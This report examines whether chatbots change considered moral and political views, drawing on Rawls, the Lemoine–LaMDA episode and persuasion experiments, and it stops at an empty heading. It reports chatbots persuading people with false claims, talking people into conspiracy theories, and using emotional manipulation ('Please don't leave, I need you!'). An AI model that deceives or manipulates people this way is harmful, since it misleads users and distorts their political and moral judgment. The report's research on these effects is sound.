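# Can Conversational AI Change People's Considered Moral and Political Views?

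## What a considered view is and how experiments measure a change in it

Researchers on AI persuasion measure how much talking with a chatbot changes people's views on political, moral and factual questions. According to reports in 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics after talking with a chatbot. One man's account proves little about people in general, but researchers have since run controlled experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, for example, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) drew on answers from 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom.

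A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text until it can reply in ordinary language, and a chatbot is a language model set up for conversation. The prompt is the text the model receives before it replies, and researchers can use it to give instructions, such as to be as persuasive as possible. Post-training is further training, after the initial training on text, that shapes how the model answers.

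Most of these experiments end by asking participants to move a slider between 0 and 100 to show how far they agree with a statement. The researchers then compare the averages. Someone who goes from 40 to 48 just after a chat may have learned something that will stay with them, or they may have been polite, tired of arguing, or briefly impressed. To tell whether a shift reflects a changed conviction, one needs some idea of what a genuine conviction is.

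### Considered judgments

The philosopher John Rawls wanted to test moral principles against people's moral judgments, but many judgments are too hasty or self-interested to serve as evidence. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he began by describing a competent judge. Such a person has normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, can imagine other people's interests as if they were his own, and will reconsider an opinion when discussion brings up new evidence or reasons.

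Rawls then listed seven marks of a considered judgment. The judge has nothing to fear or to gain from the verdict. The case involves a real conflict of interests, preferably of an ordinary kind. The judge has first inquired carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to put their side. The judge feels certain. The judgment is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places reach the same verdict on similar cases. Finally, the judge does not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle. Rawls meant to test principles against these judgments, which would be circular if the judgments came from the principles.

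Rawls put the idea more briefly in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), where he wrote that considered judgments are the ones people make under conditions favorable to the sense of justice. This excludes what they say when they hesitate, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. Considered judgments can still change. In the process Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a person weighs principles and judgments against each other and revises either until they agree, and he allowed that the person's sense of justice might shift radically along the way. Considered judgments can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that a person may have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly and still make a gross mistake with full confidence.

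This material suggests three tests of whether a conversation has changed a considered view. The new view should last, it should survive hearing the other side, and good arguments should have changed the person's mind more than bad ones do. The sections that follow use these tests as a working standard, though neither Rawls nor the experimenters proposed them as a set.

Some of these requirements are closer to Rawls's text than others. The demand to hear the other side comes almost directly from it. For Rawls, stability meant agreement among competent judges as well as constancy over time, though another encyclopedia article, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, applies the requirement to a single person, who drops any judgment that does not stay constant. In the 1951 paper, responsiveness to reasons is a quality of the judge, while a considered judgment states a preference between interests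 without giving reasons.

The tests leave out most of his seven marks. They omit certainty because critics have replied that throwing out people's hesitant judgments may distort their moral outlook further. They omit the ban on hypothetical cases because, applied strictly, it would disqualify the invented dilemmas that psychologists commonly use to study moral judgment. A change reported in such studies may therefore not count as a change in a considered view by his standard.

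### Four ways an answer can move

Persuasion by reasons is a change of mind brought about by considerations relevant to the question. For example, a voter drops her objection to a rail line after learning that it will cost half what she had thought. Deference is adopting a judgment because of who or what gave it, as when a man accepts that a tax is unfair because a chatbot says so and he assumes it knows more than he does. Outward compliance is changing an answer without changing the opinion behind it, as when a participant gives a higher rating because the researchers seem to want one. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgment through pressure, deceit or playing on feelings. In an experiment reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a companion chatbot could answer a participant's goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!"

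Democratic theory prizes persuasion by reasons. In the *Science* commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle describes the ideal as citizens who weigh the evidence for several positions and yield to the "unforced force of the better argument". Deference is easier to defend than the other two departures from that ideal, because people sensibly defer to doctors, and philosophers disagree about whether people may also defer on moral questions.

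Actual conversations mix these routes. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants took part in a persuasive dialogue alongside a second chatbot, which was also a target of the persuasion. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second chatbot was persuaded partway through than when it held out. The researchers call this conformity. It is closer to deference than to argument, because another listener's agreement adds little to the case for the position. But the slider records a one-point change the same way whether it comes from conformity or from a good reason.

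The three tests help to separate the routes only when researchers use them together. Mere compliance should fade once the participant has left the study, but a belief created by deceit may last for years, so a lasting change doesn't prove that reasons produced it. A view held out of deference can also survive hearing the other side's arguments, if the person trusts the source enough to dismiss every objection.

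### The standard experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues used a procedure typical of the field. They recruited participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants passed a short writing test, were told in a consent form that they might talk with an AI model, and received one political issue at random. They rated their attitude to it with three questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained it in a text box.

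The researchers then assigned participants at random. Some had a conversation of two to ten turns with a language model, which argued for a position the researchers had fixed in advance. Others read a static message, a persuasive text they could not reply to. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Immediately afterwards, participants answered the same attitude questions again, gave a reason for any change, and read an explanation of the study.

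The persuasive effect is the average final attitude in the conversation group minus the average final attitude in the control group, in percentage points (pp) of the scale. Random assignment justifies this subtraction. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from the research network EGAP, explains that when chance alone sorts people into groups, a difference between the groups reflects the difference in treatment plus some random noise. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for each person's starting attitude, which makes the estimate more precise. They preregistered their studies, recording their plans before collecting the data so that readers can tell the planned analyses from later ones.

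Some researchers have the control group talk to a chatbot about a neutral subject. This is called an active control, and it lets them exclude any effect of just talking to a chatbot.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can increase support for a charge on cars entering a city center. The average answer in the population is 50. The researchers recruit 2,000 people who gave low answers, averaging 30. They randomly assign half to talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge and half to talk with the same chatbot about cooking.

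| Group | Average before | Average after | Raw change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about the charge | 30 | 41 | +11 |
| Conversation about cooking | 30 | 34 | +4 |

The persuasive effect is 41 − 34 = 7 percentage points. Without a control group, a researcher would have reported 11 points, including 4 that the chatbot's arguments did not cause.

The people who talked about cooking moved because of regression to the mean. An answer on a slider reflects a person's usual opinion plus temporary influences, such as a bad mood or a careless movement of the hand. A group selected for low answers includes many people whose answers were temporarily low, and those influences do not recur the second time. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, with an average of 50 and the same spread on both occasions, the expected second answer of a group that started at 30 is 50 + 0.8 × (30 − 50) = 34.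 The persuaded group would have drifted by the same 4 points without any argument, so subtracting the control group's change removes the drift. Researchers often report separate results for people who disagreed at the outset, and those results are trustworthy only if the control group also consists of people who disagreed at the outset.

The 7 points are an average. Every participant could have moved by 7 points, or one in ten could have moved by 70 while the rest stayed where they were. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, observed that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and that it would be more informative to know how many people had crossed the midpoint.

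The basic experiment applies none of the three tests. Checking whether a view lasts requires a follow-up that measures the same people again weeks or months later. To see whether the view withstands opposing arguments, researchers must have someone present them. Responsiveness to reasons is harder to check, because researchers must vary the quality of the arguments between groups and see whether weak or false ones are less persuasive.

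### What can distort the result

When participants discuss politics and are then asked the same question as before, they can guess the study's purpose fairly easily. They may then give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Researchers try to hide their aims, with mixed success. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) did not draw attention to the persuasive framing it was testing, but it later asked participants "to reassess your opinion", which suggests that a change would be welcome. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, included distractor questions in its questionnaire, one of which was about climate change.

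Respondents giving the answers they think researchers want may be a smaller problem than feared. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset what the study was for or what result the researchers expected. On average, this made no difference to the results. Even paying respondents to give the expected answer did not change the results consistently. Mummolo and Peterson argue that respondents in an ordinary survey experiment can hardly work out the comparison because they see only one version of the material. That argument applies poorly to chatbots, but the finding applies better, because respondents who were told the aim outright still did not adjust their answers to fit it.

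*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, includes another explanation from the researcher Sood, who suspects that demand effects look absent because respondents pay little attention to anything. That seems a poor fit for conversations. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but their conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

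*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its experiment with 1,500 people, disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade made it less persuasive. If participants moved their sliders mainly to oblige, one would expect the disclosure to have produced larger shifts. The result does not rule out a point or two of politeness, since pleasing a researcher is different from yielding to a chatbot. Participants in the election experiment also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) reports, so a chatbot that did not disclose its purpose might have moved them further.

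Asking people afterwards whether they noticed anything is a weaker check. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgments and a control chatbot. The ratings for likeability and convincingness did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that participants had been unaware of the influence. The ratings do not establish this, because a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still find it no more convincing than another one.

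The opening attitude question may also make the measured effect too small, if people stick to their first answer to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers could largely dismiss such worries, and many now cite them to justify asking the question twice. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of people used to taking surveys.

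Attrition, the loss of participants partway through, biases the result when the people who leave one group differ from the people who leave the other. Suppose that in the invented example the 41-point average comes from only 900 people, because 100 found the chatbot irritating and quit, and that those 100 would have finished at 21. The true average for the whole group is then 39, and the persuasive effect is 5pp instead of 7pp. Dropout caused by technical faults is less likely to create this bias. In *The AI's Poker Face*, 14 participants dropped out because the voice agent failed to connect.

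Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants after assignment, and they found some evidence that the losses differed between conditions. They therefore reran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original attitude, and the main results held. Such low rates also limit the possible bias. If 3.5 percent of a group left, and all of them would have finished 30 points below those who stayed, the group's average would be off by about one point.

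A control group cannot correct for who signs up. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the people in the study, who are paid volunteers, used to questionnaires and willing to discuss politics with a machine. Another referee of the election experiment suspected that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot are more open to new arguments than most, and expected distraction, cynicism and reluctance to reduce the effect in a real campaign.

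## The engineer who said a chatbot changed his mind about Asimov's third law

Blake Lemoine talked with a chatbot as part of his job at Google, and nobody was measuring his opinions. The company had asked him to check whether the chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), was biased. He would have it continue a story about a man asking a bank for a loan, then change the man's age or race to see whether the ending changed. He also talked with it about religion out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he told NPR (Michigan Public, 2022).

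Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post on June 11, 2022, that Lemoine now believed LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Most of the public argument was about that claim. The article also reported that LaMDA had changed Lemoine's mind about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics. *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022) repeated this the next day.

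### The law, the objection and the butler

Asimov set out three laws for his fictional robots in a 1942 short story. The 2025 paper *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* gives them in full. Under the first, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. Under the third, it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two. The Post's report on Lemoine concerned only the third law, though some retellings refer to Asimov's laws in general.

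Lemoine had thought of this law as "building mechanical slaves", according to the NZ Herald, which published a longer account a few days after the Post. The second law is the one that demands obedience, but the third also fits his complaint because it puts the robot's survival below human orders. The robot protects itself only as an owner would want his property protected, and if he orders it into a furnace for his amusement, it has to go.

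In the exchange the Post reported, Lemoine and LaMDA discussed the difference between a butler and a slave. A butler gets paid, and LaMDA replied that it did not need money because it was an AI. The Herald describes the discussion a little differently, as a debate about how closely LaMDA resembled a human butler, in which LaMDA said it differed from one because an AI does not need money to survive.

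These accounts are short and mostly in the journalists' words. The Herald reports that Lemoine said LaMDA was persuasive enough to change his mind, but it quotes only his old objection on the subject. Neither Prater nor the Herald explains what he came to believe instead. The natural reading is that he stopped seeing the third law as a recipe for slavery. But the reply may mainly have changed his mind about LaMDA, because a system that could tell him what it needed seemed to him to have some knowledge of itself.

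### What Lemoine said later

Lemoine discussed Asimov in *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?*, a Mind Matters podcast interview first released in 2023. The host, Robert J. Marks, holds that no AI can be sentient. Lemoine told him that he had become interested in AI through science fiction, including Asimov's novels, while growing up. When Marks asked what he thought of the laws of robotics, Lemoine said they were interesting as logic puzzles, then added, "As a moral issue, I think that's a really good way to build slaves."

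This is almost exactly the objection that LaMDA had supposedly talked him out of, yet he put it in the present tense and did not mention the butler. Someone who had given up the slavery objection after a memorable conversation would have had good reason to say so here, so the remark makes the reported change look narrower or less lasting than the headlines suggested. The remark can still be reconciled with the newspaper reports. Marks had asked about all three laws, and Lemoine may still have objected to the second. He may also have been recalling what he thought as a young reader.

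Even if LaMDA did change Lemoine's view of the third law, his wider moral outlook does not seem to have changed. In an interview published in *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?* (Ruggiero, August 2023), he called it "simple hubris" to create something as intelligent as ourselves and then claim to own it. He wanted people to deal with such systems on the basis of consent and respect.

### Whether the argument answers the objection

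The reported exchange is too brief to count as a complete argument. With the missing steps filled in, it might run like this:

1. A butler serves other people, and he is not a slave.
2. The difference between him and a slave is that he gets paid.
3. Pay matters because people need money to live.
4. An AI does not need money.
5. Therefore an AI that serves without pay is not a slave.

The comparison, the point that a butler gets paid, and the fourth step come from the press accounts. The rest is inferred from what the argument needs to reach a conclusion about slavery.

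The first step of the argument has some force. According to the Herald, Lemoine objected that robots would always end up doing a human's bidding. But a butler also does other people's bidding, so service alone doesn't make someone a slave.

The second step is false, because a paid slave is still a slave if he cannot leave, and an unpaid volunteer in a soup kitchen is free. Not needing money does not rule out slavery either, since a slave can live without it if his owner feeds and houses him. Google likewise paid for the computers and electricity that LaMDA ran on. A butler differs from a slave because he can refuse a dangerous order and can give notice. A robot bound by Asimov's laws can do neither unless a human would otherwise come to harm, and the third law makes it put orders before its own survival. LaMDA's reply therefore does not answer the objection.

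A better argument would have started from LaMDA's professed wish, which Lemoine described to Ruggiero, to put humanity's needs above its own. If a robot really had that preference, the third law would partly describe what it already wanted, and obeying might be closer to devotion than to servitude. But the company that builds a robot also shapes what it wants, and a servant whose master has trained him to enjoy serving is a doubtful example of freedom. LaMDA's other professed wishes also count against the argument. SCIFI.radio quotes a post in which Lemoine wrote that LaMDA wanted "to be acknowledged as an employee of Google rather than as property". Whether someone is an employee or property distinguishes a butler from a slave much better than pay does, and by that test a robot under Asimov's laws is a slave.

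Both versions also depend on whether LaMDA was sentient. If it was not, it could not be enslaved, and Lemoine could have dropped his objection without considering the comparison with a butler. If it was sentient, its indifference to wages did little to settle whether it was a slave. Daily Philosophy's *When Is an AI System Sentient?* similarly lists whether exploiting machines is a form of slavery and whether Lemoine's program had a soul as separate questions.

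### LaMDA as a witness about itself

A butler's answer about whether he feels exploited carries weight because he knows things about his own life that an observer does not. Lemoine seems to have given LaMDA's replies the same kind of weight. He told the Herald that it was "legitimately the most intelligent person I've ever talked to", and he estimated that he had talked with it for 500 hours over six months. Someone who thinks that highly of a speaker is likely to defer to it, especially about the speaker's own needs. If LaMDA had any interests, they were also at stake, because the conversation was about how people may treat machines like it.

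There were good reasons to doubt what LaMDA told Lemoine about itself. In the transcript Lemoine published, LaMDA was asked what gave it pleasure, and its answer included spending time with friends and family. When Marks objected that a chatbot has no family, Lemoine replied that he had asked LaMDA about this, and that it considered its developers friends and family, with Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, as its mother and AlphaStar, another AI system, as its father. He had checked a doubtful statement by questioning its source again, but a language model can easily produce a second reply that fits the first, whether or not either is true.

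Google had also trained LaMDA on replies that people had rated for qualities such as being sensible, interesting and safe. Such ratings favour replies that suit the conversation, but they don't ensure that claims about the system's inner life are correct. The reply in the butler exchange was true, since software does not buy groceries, but the same is true of a spreadsheet, so the reply was no sign of self-knowledge. An article from the Prindle Institute (2022) makes the general point that people can interpret something as meaningful even if it has no meaning of its own, and gives the example of a line that an ant happens to trace in the sand.

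Lemoine's questions may also have shaped LaMDA's answers. He told Ruggiero that he had asked open-ended questions and followed LaMDA's lead. Yet near the start of the published transcript, which e-flux (2022) reprinted, he tells LaMDA that he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA's reply begins "Absolutely." The transcript marks this part of Lemoine's side as edited, so LaMDA may have received different wording. His framing could also have shaped LaMDA's reply in the butler exchange, but this is even harder to judge because the press accounts give only fragments of the discussion.

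A Google spokesperson told the Post that the company's ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient, "and lots of evidence against it", as Prater relays. Outside the company, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the claims "nonsense on stilts", according to Fortune (2023). Google placed Lemoine on leave in June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality policy and dismissed him on July 22.

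### The case for taking him seriously

Even if Lemoine was wrong about the chatbot's sentience, he could still have changed his moral opinion by thinking it through. He could state a specific objection to the third law, and the conversation addressed it by comparing a case where service seems acceptable with one where it does not. People often revise moral principles this way, and the process resembles the adjustment between principles and particular judgments that Rawls described.

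He was also an experienced user of chatbots who had studied cognitive science. He told Ruggiero that he had probed them for signs of intelligence for years and had always concluded that there was none. He had gone to military prison rather than go on supporting the war in Iraq, which suggests that he did not adopt moral views merely to please whoever he was talking to. One might expect an advocate for LaMDA's rights to become more hostile to a law that makes robots expendable. If he became less hostile, wishful thinking is a less obvious explanation, because the change did nothing for his cause.

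This makes reflection a reasonable guess about what happened, but the guess would be stronger if somebody had written down Lemoine's opinion of the third law before he met LaMDA. His earlier view comes from what he told journalists afterwards, and people who feel they have been converted may remember their old opinion as firmer than it was. He might also have reached the same conclusion by arguing with a colleague or thinking about butlers on his own. His loan stories for Google had a built-in control because he changed only one detail about the applicant, but nobody could rerun his six months with a chatbot that never discussed Asimov.

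His case also reached the newspapers because it was strange. Other people at Google talked with LaMDA, but a reporter has little reason to write about an engineer whose opinions stayed the same. The episode makes it plausible that talking with a chatbot can lead a well-informed adult to report a change in a moral view. But one case can't show how often this happens or how large the change usually is, so the controlled studies of moral judgment discussed later in this report matter more.

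### Three tests applied to one man

To count as a change in a considered view, Lemoine's new opinion should have lasted, held up after he heard the other side, and depended on good reasons.

There is little evidence on whether Lemoine's change of mind lasted, and it somewhat suggests that it didn't. Fortune (2022) repeated the claim about the third law at the end of July, after his dismissal, but the claim came from what he had told the Post in June. The 2023 podcast is better evidence because Lemoine was speaking for himself, and there he called Asimov's laws a good way to build slaves. His belief that LaMDA was sentient was much more durable. He still thought some AI systems were sentient when Futurism interviewed him, no later than April 2023, and he defended his belief about LaMDA in the interview Ruggiero published that August, more than a year after the Post's article.

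Lemoine heard objections to his view on sentience from two senior people at Google, who considered his evidence and disagreed, and from Marks, who argued with him at length. It is less clear that he weighed them. In a June 2022 post quoted by AI and Faith, he complained that his boss would never believe a computer program could be a person. "That's not science. That's faith," he wrote. That same month, he stressed that his own belief rested on religion and not on scientific understanding, according to a news report quoted by Mind Matters (2022). None of these disputes was about the third law. Marks's only objection to Asimov was that the first law might lead a robot to attack a policeman who was drawing a taser on a criminal.

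The press accounts give only one argument that a robot that must obey is a slave, and it is a poor one. Lemoine told Ruggiero that he had spent months on experiments that might have shown LaMDA's emotional language to be playacting, but these tested for sentience and could not settle whether such a robot is a slave. He may have supplied a better argument himself, as people often do when a remark sets them thinking, or he may have accepted a weak one because of who he thought was making it. To find out which, a researcher would have had to give him the same argument from an anonymous author, or a worse one from LaMDA, and see whether his opinion of the law still changed.

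## Four readings of the evidence

Lemoine may have reasoned his way to a new opinion of the third law, or he may have taken LaMDA's word for it. The same question arises about the thousands of people who have since changed their answers after talking with a chatbot in an experiment. Researchers mostly accept that the answers change, but disagree about why and about whether the change matters outside a study.

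Researchers disagree about what effects persuasive AI will have and why it changes people's minds. Some expect it to shift power, while others think its effects will stay small because attention is scarce and opinions are hard to change. Some think chatbots persuade by supplying relevant facts, while others suspect that people take the chatbots' verdicts and claims on trust.

### AI as a stronger persuader than people

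In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had language models compete with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. They concluded that the models are more persuasive in text conversations. Christopher Summerfield, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, supervised the project.

According to the argument about power, elections, lobbying battles and fundraising drives are contests, so it matters which side is more persuasive. Even if the public is hard to persuade, a campaign with slightly better persuaders can win a close vote. Until now that advantage has come from a stronger case or more talented advocates. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it could instead come from access to the most capable AI. Large companies, well-funded campaigns and states would be best placed to get that access,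 and could use the AI to replace the professional persuaders they now employ.

Equal access would not remove the problem. Suppose both sides in a referendum can use the same model, but its developer lets it argue for only one of them. The developer then influences the result without joining the campaign. This is the most worrying part of the argument, because it holds even if both sides are equally rich.

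Hackenburg and colleagues concede that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots groups compete with established rivals. They also list obstacles. An AI may not reach the people its users want to persuade, its effects shrink over the following months, and long text conversations about policy are hard to bring about unless someone pays for them. The experiments show who is more persuasive in a conversation, but the claim that this advantage will bring power is a forecast.

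### Scarce attention and stubborn opinions

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that commentators have overestimated what generative AI can do to elections. They start from experiments showing that campaign advertising changes few votes, although parties spend enormous sums on it. They quote Kalla and Broockman, who combined field experiments on American general elections and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose.

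Voters come to an election with party loyalties, social identities and interests, and they mostly pick sources they already agree with. New information usually changes their views only a little. A fact-check, for instance, reliably corrects a false belief about a politician but hardly changes how people feel about him.

A message must be seen before it can persuade, and voters already receive more political messages than they can take in. Lower costs do not solve this. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers estimated that chatbots cost less per voter than traditional methods, but found that traditional methods are currently easier to scale up.

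Simon and Altay add that people are not gullible. They draw on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, author of *Not Born Yesterday*, who also wrote *Misinformation Reloaded?* with them. That article calls fears about AI and misinformation overblown. They argue that people give too much weight to their own beliefs and too little to what others tell them, and more often doubt true news stories than believe false ones. People accept surprising claims, such as that continents move, mainly from sources that have proved competent and reliable, and AI has not yet earned that trust.

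Simon and Altay do not dispute that chatbots change minds in experiments, but they doubt that people would hold the same conversations without being paid. Their evidence on campaigns comes mostly from advertisements and other contact that campaigns initiate, whereas people choose to open a chatbot. A party's chatbot has to compete for attention, but hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose assistants each week, sometimes about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. The survey that Simon and Altay cite to show that few people trusted or used AI for political news is from 2024, and they themselves expected trust to rise as the models became more accurate.

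### Relevant facts

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by what it does for the believer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand describe the resulting pessimism about changing believers' minds. If a conspiracy belief meets a psychological need or expresses loyalty to a group, people at some level want to hold it and will ignore evidence against it. They proposed a simpler explanation, that earlier corrections had failed because the evidence was not good enough or did not address the believer's own reasons.

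Someone who thinks the moon landing was a hoax because the flag seems to wave needs an explanation of the flag, not a leaflet about NASA's budget, and then an answer to whatever they bring up next. Few people know enough to do this for every theory, but a language model can answer each point as it arises. Rand told MIT Sloan that debunking may be difficult because it is "hard to marshal just the right set of facts". In another MIT Sloan article, Pennycook concluded that evidence matters much more than researchers had thought, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs".

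If this is right, a chatbot can benefit believers by giving them a more accurate view and reasons they can repeat to someone else, which is close to what Rawls asked of a competent judge. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello sees the results as reason for optimism about people's willingness to change their beliefs "when shown good arguments".

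But people can respond to evidence without being able to judge it, so someone who changes his mind on hearing a relevant fact may also do so on hearing a made-up claim. The three researchers raised this possibility and later tested it with others. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots could also talk people into conspiracy theories. It concluded that claims persuade if they merely look like facts, because people cannot check them mid-conversation. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies but left it about as good at debunking them as before. So the hopeful conclusion now depends on how developers build and instruct the models, as well as on how people reason.

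### Verdicts and claims taken on trust

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) argue in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that being convinced by a chatbot's reasons can help a person grow morally and intellectually, whereas deferring to it can prevent or even reverse that growth.

Experiments by Landes and colleagues suggested that people often defer to a chatbot's moral advice. The advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. The researchers infer that people check whether each piece of advice seems good enough, a standard the researchers consider too low for moral questions.

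Argyle focuses on factual claims that people cannot check. In her commentary on two large studies of political persuasion, she notes that much of the information the chatbots supplied was false, and that the false information persuaded people as well as true information did. She thinks that basing political decisions on invented evidence fundamentally threatens the legitimacy of democratic government. She also mentions the concern that closely tailoring a chatbot's messages to one person may narrow the range of arguments that person hears.

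Deferring to a verdict and absorbing a false claim are different failures. If a chatbot had made up the low cost that won over the voter in the rail-line example, she would still have reasoned sensibly, but from a false premise. Unlike someone who merely deferred, she could give reasons for her new view and defend it in an argument, so it would look considered to her and to others.

Everyone takes most facts on trust. Hardly anyone who believes that smoking causes cancer has read the medical studies, and Mercier's work suggests that such trust is sensible when a source has earned it. The same reasoning would apply to chatbots only if people had some way of noticing when one is unreliable, and Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that they do. Participants who had heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their conversation partner had made things up.

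### Which readings fit together

Tappin co-authored both papers led by Hackenburg that found chatbots to be effective persuaders. Yet in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin calls concern about AI persuading whole populations "rather overblown", because getting people's attention is a bigger obstacle than making the message more persuasive. These positions are consistent, since a chatbot can persuade nearly everyone who discusses politics with it and still matter little if few people do. Tappin's view conflicts with the argument about power only in its forecast of how many people chatbots will reach.

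Simon and Altay rely on two separate claims, that attention is scarce and that people are good at resisting bad information. Tappin relies only on the claim about attention. Evidence that people readily accept false statements from a chatbot would therefore weaken Simon and Altay's case but not Tappin's.

Either view of the consequences is compatible with either explanation of the cause. Simon and Altay think that chatbots persuade by giving facts and answering specific objections. Hackenburg and colleagues also attribute AI's advantage to the amount of information it provides, though they doubt that people can tell which of it is accurate. Argyle is alarmed about false information but has a modest view of AI's abilities. In December 2025, before the contest with expert persuaders was published, she judged AI a very good but probably not superhuman persuader. Rand discussed both debunking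 and shifting voters' preferences on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), so the hope and the worry can come from the same researcher.

The two explanations of the cause also overlap, since people may respond to facts that they take on trust. Costello and colleagues now hold roughly this view. Researchers still disagree about whether people give good reasons more weight than bad ones. Costello's optimism and Mercier's view that the public is discerning both require that they do, but Landes and Argyle give grounds to doubt it.

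### What would decide between them

The size of the effect matters most on subjects where people have firm opinions. Argyle expects party loyalty, vote choice, prejudice and views on highly moralized issues to resist change. Argyle expects views on policies that get little public attention to shift more easily. Evidence that chatbots move only opinions about obscure policies would favor Simon and Altay, while large shifts in voting intentions would strengthen the argument about power.

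Researchers can test why people are persuaded by keeping the arguments the same and changing what participants believe about their source. If the label makes no difference, the arguments themselves are probably persuading people. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports such an experiment, and according to Carnegie Mellon University, debunking worked under either description. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people also defer to human experts, so a better test would include a source that nobody has reason to trust. Researchers can also forbid the chatbot to use facts. If it persuades just as well without them, that is evidence against the view that facts explain its persuasiveness.

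Comparing AI with human persuaders is most informative about AI's power when the humans are skilled, prepared and well paid. If the AI still persuades more effectively, it gives campaigns something they could not get by hiring people. If the humans do as well as the AI, or if a good leaflet does, AI's advantage is mostly cost. Neither result would establish why people changed their minds, since the AI might persuade them by giving better reasons or by producing claims faster than anyone can question them.

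Moral judgments help separate the two causes because facts alone settle few moral questions. If chatbots changed factual beliefs but not moral judgments, that would support Costello and colleagues' explanation. If moral judgments changed as easily as factual beliefs, without any new information or argument, deference would be the more likely explanation. Researchers would need to examine what the chatbot wrote, because a good comparison can give someone a sound reason to change a moral view without adding new facts. If moral views hardly changed, that would support the idea that people's deeper opinions are hard to change.

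Costello's optimism is most vulnerable on the quality of reasons, because it requires sound reasons to persuade better than weak ones and true claims to persuade better than false ones. If advice without reasons works as well as advice with good reasons, Landes and colleagues are right to suspect deference. If plausible falsehoods work as well as truths, Argyle's worry is justified. People might also reject nonsense but still believe plausible falsehoods, which would make them less gullible than critics fear but easier to deceive than Mercier's view implies.

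How long a change lasts is mainly evidence about its consequences. Effects that vanish within days would support Simon and Altay's view, while effects that last for months would make the argument about power more plausible. Lasting effects would also give some support to the view that reasons persuade people, because psychologists have found that opinions formed with little thought tend to fade sooner.

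Reach is the hardest question to study in a paid experiment because researchers would have to see whether people choose to talk with a persuasive chatbot in ordinary life, and whether they then vote, give or campaign differently. Hackenburg and colleagues' forecast would look right if many did, whereas Simon and Altay's would look right if most people ignored the chatbot or voted as before. Tappin adds that the chatbot should be compared with whatever people would have seen otherwise. A chatbot that replaces a misleading advertisement could change many votes and still leave voters better informed.

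## How far one conversation moves political views

Argyle expects vote choice to be among the hardest political opinions to change. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change it. In late summer 2024, they had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and another on a ballot measure in Massachusetts.

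Many earlier studies gave people something to read. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested static messages about proposed policies. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote messages in real time, some of them tailored to facts about the reader. The messages persuaded people, but the tailored ones did not work detectably better than the generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) added interaction with the model, which was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message either. It therefore remained unclear whether a conversation would persuade people more than a written message.

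### Three elections and a ballot measure

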